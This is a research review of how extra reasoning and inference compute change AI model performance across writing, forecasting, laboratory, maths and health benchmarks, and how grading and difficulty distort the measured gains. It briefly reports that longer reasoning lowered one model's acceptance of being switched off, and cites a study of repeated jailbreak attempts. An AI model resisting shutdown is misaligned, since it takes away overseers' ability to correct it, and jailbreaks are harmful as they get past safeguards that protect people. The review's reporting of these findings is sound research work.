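Letting models reason before they answer, compared with no reasoning, also brings small gains. According to *R2-Write* (2026), reasoning improved the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than in mathematics. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), ten models filled in missing parts of stories. Most kinds of reasoning prompt helped slightly, but telling the models to think through counterfactuals made the stories worse.

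*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) found that reasoning models were clearly better at scientific creativity but that performance then plateaued, with o3 scoring about the same at low, medium and high effort. However, o3 also used about the same number of tokens at each setting, so the plateau is weak evidence of how more reasoning would affect scores.

Models don't always write as well as they can, at least according to the judges in one experiment. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models received the same writing tasks with or without a passage urging them to do their best. In paired comparisons, judges preferred the texts written with the passage 84% of the time for essays, 81% for grant abstracts and 62% for translations. The experiment varied the instructions, not the token budget, so extra compute might not bring the same improvement.

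### Following instructions

Longer reasoning can make a model worse at following simple instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models with and without reasoning before they answered, and found that reasoning could make them less compliant.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested how the amount of reasoning affects how well a model follows instructions. The researchers made a small version of DeepSeek R1 continue reasoning when it would have stopped, between two and eight times. The more often it had to continue, the less well it followed the instructions. One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning puts more text between the user's request and the answer, so the model misses part of the request.

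A program can check a word limit perfectly, so poor grading is unlikely to explain the result. Extra compute doesn't guarantee a gain even when a check is easy, because the model may not make the check. Both papers date from May 2025, and the experiment that forced longer reasoning used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in current models.

### Forecasting

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

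An agent that searched the web and then chose a probability did much worse at low effort than at the higher settings. Effort made much less difference to the scores of a second agent, which followed a fixed procedure. It first calculated a starting probability from a suitable model, such as one based on a share's price and volatility, and then adjusted the odds for each relevant piece of news. For example, a starting probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. News that is 1.5 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

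The fixed procedure seems to replace some of the reasoning that the ordinary agent had to do. It also helped at medium effort, improving the average score on a larger set of Polymarket questions from 0.134 to 0.123. The market's prices scored worse, at 0.149.

Cao and colleagues compared the structured agent with three "deep research" agents, which plan long investigations and read many pages, on 142 forecasting questions. All three searched more, cost more and forecast less accurately than the structured agent.

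So forecasting seems to improve with some extra effort, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-5 got better at predicting which research ideas would succeed as its thinking budget grew.

### Research judgement

The largest gain is on a laboratory problem where a result can look good but be wrong. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked agents to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. Each agent could design and run four heating experiments and fit a supplied simulator to the data. For each property, it had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

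In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. Its best fit could look nearly perfect and still give the wrong conductivity, so the agent had no reliable way to check its answer. The researchers could check it because they had simulated the "real" plate and knew the true values. The table shows how often the stated ranges contained those values.

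| Model | Effort | Typical output tokens | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Default (medium) | 3,500 | 62% |
| | High | 5,100 | 76% |
| | Extra-high | 47,200 | 97% |
| | Maximum | 75,700 | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Default | 3,300 | 94% |
| | Maximum | 19,200 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 2,800 | 80% |
| | Medium | 4,100 | 85% |
| | Default | 20,800 | 99% |
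| | Maximum | 98,300 | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No thinking | 800 | 22% |
| | Thinking | 8,200 | 21% |

An agent could always include the true value by giving a very wide range, so the main score adds the width of the range to a heavy penalty for missing the value. By that measure, Opus 5.5 did 28 times better at extra-high effort than at its default, and Astra did about twice as well at maximum. Fable 5.2 did somewhat worse at maximum than at its default, but nearly all of those runs hit a limit on input tokens. The same limit explains most of the dip for Opus at maximum, where some runs never submitted an answer. Doubling the limit for those runs raised Opus's figure to 99%.

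With extra reasoning, Opus more often identified the physics missing from the simulator, doing so in 92% of runs at extra-high effort compared with 35% at default. It also became better at choosing which experiment to trust. Astra instead designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was accurate, for example by heating the plate only gently.

Simple advice helped much less than this reasoning. Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models, running at default effort, that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider, but nothing changed. Describing Astra's strategy to Opus improved its score 2.5-fold, far less than the gain from extra-high effort.

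More tokens didn't help every model. Gemma wrote ten times as much with thinking on and did no better. The open-weight Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, nearly as many as Opus at maximum effort, but its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. The test covers only one kind of laboratory problem. It is still better evidence than most results on judgement, because the researchers registered the main effort comparison in advance and no model graded the answers.

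### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the prompt begins with "You have an apple and an orange", continues with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

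With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all the questions that contained irrelevant details. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the irrelevant details were snippets of computer code. The model would consider the simple answer and then go back to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the questions without code and improved with longer reasoning on those with code.

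Longer reasoning seemed to hurt DeepSeek R1 much more. When the prompt contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest of five sampled answers to each question to 30% on the longest. But, as in mathematics, a long answer may result from confusion rather than cause it. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such drop. The results for Opus 4 are more convincing because its accuracy fell in both tests.

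In another task, closer to everyday judgement, the models predicted students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. With no reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study time, which was the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few examples of real students and their grades largely fixed the problem.

Longer reasoning also changed some models' answers to questions about themselves. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, that share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

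Gema and colleagues designed the main tasks to expose failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. The same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer.

There seems to be no published rerun of these tasks on the models of 2026. Related tests mostly show wasted tokens and small losses:

- **Easy mathematics:** GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025).
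- **Science questions:** a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, according to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026). At the larger budget, it spoiled nearly three right answers for each wrong one it corrected.
- **Six open models:** *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds that later reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged, with somewhat more losses than gains.
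- **Repeated answers:** Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 3.7% with more samples per question in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), a change that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved.

Several of these models are old or small, and the last test used more attempts rather than one longer attempt. We don't know whether a current frontier model would still miscount an apple and an orange, but it would be easy to test.

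### Are the graders hiding the gains?

Extra compute helped most when answers were checked against actual events or known values, and least when people or models judged them. This may be because those judges missed real improvements. But differences between the tasks may also explain the pattern, since the forecasting and laboratory agents could gather new information, while the models that gave health advice or wrote stories could not.

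The fiction study shows how unreliable both kinds of grader can be. Two readers agreed on which story they preferred overall 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. All seven readers agreed on a few pairs, and each reader's choices followed a fairly consistent taste, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Because their tastes differed, a modest improvement in the stories could easily go unnoticed.

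A model judge made the opposite error, preferring the story from the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. Between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, but R1 won only 42.9% of the readers' votes. The judge had matched human ratings reasonably well on older stories. It tended to favour shorter sentences, but that can't explain its choices between the DeepSeek models, whose sentences were about equally long. A study that relied on this judge alone would have found a large advantage for reasoning where readers saw little or none.

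A better experiment would have the same model answer at several effort settings and mix in answers that a skilled editor had improved. If graders noticed the editor's improvements but saw no difference between effort settings, extra compute probably wasn't helping. If they missed the editor's improvements too, the grading would be at fault. Detecting the 2.9-point difference in the fiction study would also take roughly 770 pairs of stories per setting instead of 20, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

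In a blind test, physicians could grade health advice that models wrote at different effort settings, with and without a search tool. If the physicians' grades rose with effort where GPT-4o-mini's did not, GPT-4o-mini's grading would partly explain the flat curve. If only the search tool raised the physicians' grades, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

Persuasion would be another good test, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they read an argument, without having to judge the argument's quality. None of the experiments described here measures persuasion. A useful experiment would keep the model and the length of the argument fixed and vary only how much the model reasons before writing, since a longer argument might persuade more people just by containing more points.

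## How far do difficulty and benchmark design explain the differences?

Unreliable grading is only one way a benchmark can hide or exaggerate the value of extra compute. Benchmarks in different subjects also differ in how hard their questions are, how many tokens they allow and whether models have already seen the answers. These differences may explain some of the apparent effect of subject matter.

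### Ceilings and floors

A gain of five percentage points is modest for a model that starts at 50%, but for one that starts at 95% it would remove every remaining error. The logit scale avoids this problem because it has no top or bottom. The logit of a success rate *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A one-logit improvement raises a score of 50% to 73%, but it raises a score of 95% only to 98% and a score of 2% only to 5%. The same improvement can therefore add 23 points on one benchmark and 3 on another.

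Test designers use this scale in a simple model that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies to AI. In this model, the logit of an AI system's chance of answering a question correctly equals the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. If extra compute raised ability by a fixed amount, the logit would rise by the same amount for every question, whatever its subject. Real gains may not follow this pattern, but it is a useful baseline for judging whether domains differ.

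Here are the effects of raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort on both scales:

| Benchmark | Low effort | High effort | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 92.5% | 42.1 | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 14.9% | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 49.4% | 67.8% | 18.4 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 85.9% | 90.0% | 4.1 | 0.4 |
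| HealthBench | 53.0% | 57.6% | 4.6 | 0.2 |

On the logit scale, Humanity's Last Exam overtakes customer service and software repair because its scores are close to the floor. The ratio between AIME and HealthBench grows from nine to 13 because the AIME score was approaching its ceiling. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its logit figure is only a rough equivalent.

Ceiling effects also distort comparisons between math benchmarks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro went from High to Max effort, it gained nine times as many points on the very hard Apex problems as on HMMT, where it started at 94%. Measured in logits, its gain on Apex was only twice its gain on HMMT.

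The AISI study is less vulnerable to this problem. McFadyen and colleagues report average scores between 42% and 67% at the full budget on its four main benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. In that range, a one-point change in score corresponds to roughly the same change in logits on each benchmark.

### Easy and hard questions in one benchmark

Difficulty can change the gain even when the subject, question format and model stay the same. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model answered each question 20 times using ordinary written reasoning. A question counted as easy if more than 75% of the answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were.

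They then used more compute in four ways: voting, self-revision, debates between copies of the model, and a layered system in which copies combine one another's answers. The table shows the average result at 15 to 20 times the original compute.

| Questions | Ordinary working | 15–20 times the compute | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 0.3 |
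| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 0.8 |

Hard questions gained the most from extra compute, whether measured in points or in logits. Easy questions gained little in points but more than medium ones in logits, so their small gain in points mostly reflects the ceiling on scores.

The gain on hard questions may be somewhat overstated. If the 8.4% comes from the same 20 answers that the researchers used to sort the questions, some questions counted as hard only because the model was unlucky. The model's score on those questions would rise in a new set of answers even without extra compute. The same effect would cause the gain on easy questions to be understated.

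These groups differ by about seven points, which is enough to account for many of the smaller gaps between domains but much too little to account for the 37-point gap between AIME and HealthBench.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, controlled difficulty more precisely by changing the size of a problem. They gave five small versions of DeepSeek R1 four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding the number at a given position in a list. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew:

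*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × e^(−*n*/*ν*)

Here *n* is the length of the list, *p*₀ is the success rate on the smallest problems, *p*∞ is the rate on extremely large ones, and *ν* sets how quickly the success rate falls as the list gets longer. *ν* was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If success starts at 100% and falls towards zero, these values imply that the smallest model adds 100 numbers correctly 2% of the time and the largest 76%.

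When the models had to find a number in a list, their correct answers also took 3.3 to 3.7 times as many tokens if the list was ten times as long. A tight token cap would therefore make the same task look independent of inference compute with short lists and highly dependent on it with long ones.

The benefit of reasoning can vary just as much within a single task. In the logic problems of *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), the accuracy of models that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or zero as the problems grew, while reasoning models stayed almost perfect.

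Matching tasks from different fields by their theoretical difficulty doesn't work. *LLM Complexity* (2026) ranked 12 computing tasks, from sorting a list to an NP-hard puzzle, by the number of steps an ideal program needs in the worst case. The ranking had little relation to how many tokens five open-weight models used. A model's own success rate is a better measure of how hard a task is for that model.

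Subjects often differ widely in starting accuracy. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a gpt-oss model at high effort on 50 graduate-level questions from each of 72 fields. Its accuracy ranged from 21% in aquaculture to 77% in mathematics. If extra compute then helped one of these two fields more than the other, the cause could be the subject or the difference in starting accuracy.

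*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) suggests that difficulty affects scores on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam far more than subject does. Across 36 models, subject explained only about 4% of the variation left after accounting for each model's overall ability and each question's difficulty. Because the study compared models rather than compute budgets, it doesn't show whether some subjects gain more from compute than others.

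### The mix of difficulties

Two benchmarks with the same average score can gain very different amounts from extra inference compute. Suppose every question on one benchmark has a 50% chance of success, while on another, half of the questions have a 2% chance and the other half 98%. Both averages are 50%. If extra compute raises the log-odds of success on every question by one, the first average rises by about 23 points and the second by about 2.

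The mix of difficulties matters just as much for repeated attempts. The table shows pass@k for three invented benchmarks on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. On the "equal" benchmark, every problem has a 10% success rate. On the "spread" benchmark, the problems are divided equally among success rates of 36%, 3.6%, 0.36% and 0.036%. On the "all or nothing" benchmark, the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

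| Attempts per problem | Equal | Spread | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 58% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% | 10% |

The same formula for repeated attempts produces all three curves, and only the mix of difficulties differs. An evaluator who saw only the curves might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks test different kinds of ability.

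Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this idea to explain a puzzle in the results of Brown and colleagues. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. But across a whole benchmark, the improvement often follows a much slower power law:

−ln(average pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

When most problems have been solved, the left-hand side is close to the share still unsolved. Ten times as many attempts cut that share to a tenth if *b* is 1, but only to about a third if *b* is 0.5.

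The hardest problems largely determine how quickly the overall success rate improves with more attempts, because they are nearly the only ones left unsolved after a few hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the power law appears if and only if the number of problems with a success rate *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). A smaller *b* means a larger share of nearly impossible problems and slower overall improvement.

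They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that people had repeatedly tried to get AI models to answer, a practice known as jailbreaking. Both of these very different tasks produced power laws, except that jailbreaking success against Llama 3 8B improved faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the improvement.

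So we can infer little about the subject from the shape of a repeated-attempts curve alone. The proof covers only independent attempts where any success earns credit, but the curve for one long attempt should depend in a similar way on how the minimum compute needed varies across tasks. If every task on a benchmark needs a minimum of about a million tokens, the score will jump there and stay flat elsewhere.

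### Where the measurement starts

AISI's two accounts of its results seem inconsistent on software tasks. The summary reports that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points beyond the usual budgets.

Both accounts can be right because they measure gains from different points on the same curves. Other evaluators' time and turn limits vary, so the usual budgets range from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measured the gain from the top of each range, after most of the improvement had happened.

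The top of the TerminalBench range is also high for most tasks. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, which only the longest tasks receive, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The usual budget for a typical task is probably much closer to one million tokens, so the 25% figure may be a better guide to what ordinary evaluations miss. AISI doesn't specify whether that figure is relative or in percentage points. The model average on TerminalBench ended at about 66%, so it would have started near 53% if the gain is relative and near 41% if it is in percentage points.

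A fairer way to compare the five benchmarks is to divide each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
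| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench goes from nearly flat to almost as steep as FrontierMath, while HealthBench remains flat. The TerminalBench figure is very rough because it is extrapolated from a small increase in budget to a tenfold one, which widens the margin of error to about seven points.

### Format, grading, leaks and time limits

Multiple-choice scores understate any improvement. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and extra compute raises this to 60%. If it guesses among four options on the rest, its score rises from 55% to 70%, so a gain of 20 points becomes 15. Guessing also makes pass@k almost meaningless. With ten options, 80 blind guesses would include the right answer 99.98% of the time.

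The rules for choosing and accepting an answer can matter more than the subject. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive reasoning models on mathematics, programming and two kinds of agent task. In one set-up, each model wrote three answers and chose one. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the average score in mathematics by 4.0 points and lowered it in programming by 8.6 points.

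But many of the programming failures were counted as wrong answers because the model didn't name a usable choice. When the researchers kept the first available program in such cases, the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6. When they instead chose the program that passed the most public examples, the gain was 6.8 points. The models had written the same programs each time, so a small decision about how the software handled these cases determined whether mathematics or programming seemed to benefit more.

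Missing software can also lower a benchmark score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% on the programming problems, and 99% after Yang and colleagues installed a standard mathematics library that some of its programs needed.

Leaked answers can make the gain from extra compute look smaller or larger than it is. A model that has memorised the answers starts with a high score and has less room to improve. Without any working, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on well-known competitions but 45% on less familiar problems, so reasoning could add at most 20 points on the first group and 55 on the second. The gain is overstated if a model finds the answers during the test. Removing the official fixes from SWE-Bench Pro reduced the average gain from higher effort from 29 points to 11.

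Limits on time or length mainly hurt the runs that use the most compute. When Hariri and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, 16% of its high-effort attempts reached the cap of 81,920 tokens, and none of its low-effort attempts did. The measured benefit of high effort was therefore probably smaller than the full benefit. Readers often can't check for this, because 69% of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed didn't report a token limit and 77% didn't report a time limit.

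### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test of whether the subject matters would match individual problems and not just average scores:

1. Collect new problems in each subject, with answers that are easy to grade and hard to guess.
2. Have one model attempt every problem many times on a small budget, such as 2,000 tokens. Pair problems from different subjects that have about the same success rate.
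3. Run the model again on the paired problems at 2,000, 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million tokens, with the same tools and no separate time limit. The new runs at 2,000 tokens provide a baseline that luck in the pairing hasn't affected.
4. Compare the gains in logits. A statistical model should estimate them from all the attempts together, because the logits of 0% and 100% are infinite.

To separate the effect of inference compute from that of difficulty, researchers have to set the compute budgets themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that models write more on harder problems, so comparing short answers with long ones would partly compare easier problems with harder ones.

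The test would also need many problems. A difference of half a logit between two subjects is about 12 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 500 problems per subject, with one attempt at each budget. The AISI study used 12 problems from FrontierMath.

No study seems to meet all of these conditions. *GIM* (2026) comes closest in its scale of measurement. It estimates each question's difficulty, puts the results on a logit scale and breaks down the gains from thinking by category. Its scores therefore remain comparable when one category has harder questions than another.

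Yang and colleagues apply one budget rule to the same models in several domains, but the models' starting scores vary widely between domains. With a single attempt, the five models scored between 66% and 99% in programming, while on terminal tasks four scored zero and the fifth scored 10%. The researchers warn that difficulty, feedback and procedure all change along with the subject, so the study can't isolate the effect of any of them.

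### Which differences survive

Difficulty and benchmark design are least able to explain why extra inference compute helps more in competition mathematics than in recall and health conversations. gpt-oss-120b started close to 50% on both AIME and HealthBench, but its gain in logits was 13 times larger on AIME. The mix of question difficulties could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5's recall rose only from 37.4% at low effort to 40.7% at high effort, or 0.14 logits, although it had plenty of room to improve. We would expect a small gain in recall anyway, because a model can't reason its way to a fact that its weights don't contain.

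The flat curve on HealthBench is less certain to reflect something about medicine itself. Score ceilings and starting compute budgets don't explain it, but a grader that is insensitive to differences in answer quality might still do so.

The evidence for a general difference between mathematics and software is much weaker. Performance may rise almost as steeply with inference compute on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and software tasks vary too much to count as one domain. Enabling thinking improved DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.9 logits in contest programming and by 0.3 in software repair, though in repair the model could take many steps with or without thinking.

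The ranking of customer service, software repair and expert academic questions by gain is unreliable because it depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or logits. The small gain on MMLU is partly a ceiling effect. Customer service gained more than four times as much as MMLU in percentage points, but only twice as much in logits.

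## Do the differences last as models improve?

The remaining differences could come from the tasks themselves or from how developers currently train models. If training is the cause, new methods could make extra inference compute as useful for health advice as it is for competition mathematics. Better models also need less compute to reach a given score, so a difference measured today may soon apply only to harder tasks.

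### What a model learns from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic check finds correct. In a common version, the model attempts one problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then adjusts the weights to make the attempts with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

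Suppose a model gets 4 of 16 attempts at an equation right, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If the model put its answer back into the equation in most of the right attempts, it will do so more often in future, although nobody told it to. If the right attempts also tend to be longer, its reasoning will get longer. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt's score equals the average.

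The method needs a large supply of problems whose answers can be checked reliably, which is available in mathematics and programming but not in short-story writing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks to train its open-weight model Beam. Scores across the company's tests kept rising as it used more compute for this training, with no sign of a plateau.

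More of this training can lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning. The reward depends on the answer, so a model can learn to search for longer or to search more efficiently. An experimental method in *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added about 2,300 tokens of reasoning on AIME problems and 1,700 on programming contest problems. But the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) learned to reason more briefly. On AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

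### Does the skill carry over?

Training on checkable tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern appeared before reasoning models did. Sprague and colleagues found much the same thing in 2024 in models that were simply told to show their working. But those models' ordinary training text probably contained far more worked solutions in mathematics than in most other subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

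Some habits learned in mathematics do carry over to other subjects. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained to reason more briefly about mathematics. On science, law and general knowledge questions, one version of the training cut its average length from 4,401 tokens to 935, while its accuracy went from 59.6% to 60.6%. The model had learned to stop sooner, so the result doesn't show whether training on mathematics also makes a model better at using long reasoning elsewhere.

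The laboratory experiment by Weston and colleagues is better evidence on that point. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better when it reasoned for longer, although its developers are unlikely to have trained it on many tasks involving heated plates and a faulty simulator. So at least some of the skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar tasks in the strongest models.

Developers can also make automatic checks possible in more domains. For example, software can score forecasts about past events because their outcomes are known. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a small model that, after further training on forecasting, was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

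For advice and writing, a developer can draw up a list of criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, and have another model mark each answer against it. The marks then serve as the reward, even when they are wrong. The judge in the fiction study disagreed sharply with readers, and training on marks from a judge like that would push a model towards writing the judge marks highly, whether or not readers like it.

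Such training could raise scores without making extra compute any more useful. To find out, researchers would have to test the model at several effort settings before and after the training, and use different graders for the test.

### Harder tasks, reliability and fewer tokens

METR notes that new models seem to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If every score had instead become cheaper by the same factor, the whole curve of score against spending would have shifted to the left.

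McFadyen and colleagues measured this by splitting the progress between model generations into three parts:

- **Reach:** the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so that one lucky success doesn't count.
- **Reliability:** how often its runs succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency:** how many output tokens it uses to solve them.

The table shows where newer models did significantly better.

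| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Better | Better | Better |
| TerminalBench | Better | Better | Better |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Better | Better | Better |
| FrontierMath | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Better | Better | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Better | No clear change | Better |

Reach and reliability account for most of the progress. The gains in reach were largest on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On those two benchmarks and TerminalBench, these gains came disproportionately from harder tasks.

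Newer models wrote passing replies to somewhat more of the HealthBench conversations and used fewer tokens, but unlike on the other benchmarks, they didn't pass more consistently. The grader's errors may have hidden a modest improvement in consistency.

The savings on the same four benchmarks were similar when the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved. Without this restriction, the efficiency results could have been misleading, because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens.

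Newer models also started to succeed at smaller budgets. Their scores then rose faster with more tokens on every benchmark except HealthBench, so the difference between HealthBench and the other benchmarks grew over these generations.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found less change in the slopes. In published benchmark results, models from each successive half-year scored higher at a given number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores peaked. But the slopes showed no consistent trend, and on AIME they flattened, as expected when scores approach 100%. This doesn't really conflict with the result from McFadyen and colleagues, who followed each model along its own curve, because Ruiloba Portilla's slopes come from comparing different models.

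The benefit of extra tokens may also shift towards harder tasks as models improve. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which were released together but differ ninefold in training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's, but on a customer service test the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage was generally biggest on the hardest benchmarks.

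### Reasoning for longer than in training

A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training might stop improving past that point when people use it, or it might still be improving at a million tokens. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second case compute extrapolation and argues that it could matter more than ordinary test-time scaling.

The definition needs a boundary that a few unusually long training tasks can't move. Tillman therefore chooses an amount of compute per task, N, such that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Anything a model gains beyond N counts as extrapolation, and two numbers describe it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier part of the curve predicts:

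score at C = *f*(N) + *p* × [*f*(C) − *f*(N)]

Here C is an amount of compute greater than N, and *f* is a curve fitted to the scores below N. Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50% at N, and the fitted curve predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 60% at a million tokens, *p* is 0.5. If its score stops rising at two million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

Tillman believes that the first reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, couldn't benefit from more compute than they had used in training. He thinks developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they don't know how much compute developers use on each training task.

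The benchmark results fit his account. On FrontierMath, for example, later models mostly kept improving at budgets where the older ones had levelled off. But developers may also have trained the later models on longer tasks. If so, the continued improvement would reflect that training rather than extrapolation.

Tillman expects the highest ceilings in domains where a model can easily recognise partial progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. He also expects extrapolation to reach other domains as models get better at noticing small differences in quality. If he is right, the current differences between kinds of task would last for a while and then shrink. When that happens would depend on how well models can judge their own work.

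Good feedback doesn't guarantee that current agents will keep improving as they run longer. In *Humans Still Beat AI in the Long Horizon*, Mang gave agents the problem from a two-week programming contest held in 2022. The agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best human contestants kept improving over the two weeks.

### The same score for less compute

Abilities that once required long reasoning can be trained into a model's weights. In distillation, a developer lets a strong model reason at length, keeps the good results and trains another model on them. The new model may reach similar answers in fewer steps. Ruiloba Portilla points out that cheaper inference makes this training data cheaper to produce, although outsiders can't see how far developers repeat this process.

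Other improvements in training also reduce the inference compute that models need. Newer models can do some mathematics with no written working, and training for recall let small models produce facts in fewer attempts. Models trained with more compute also need fewer tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations scored 70% on GPQA Diamond with 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million for the same score.

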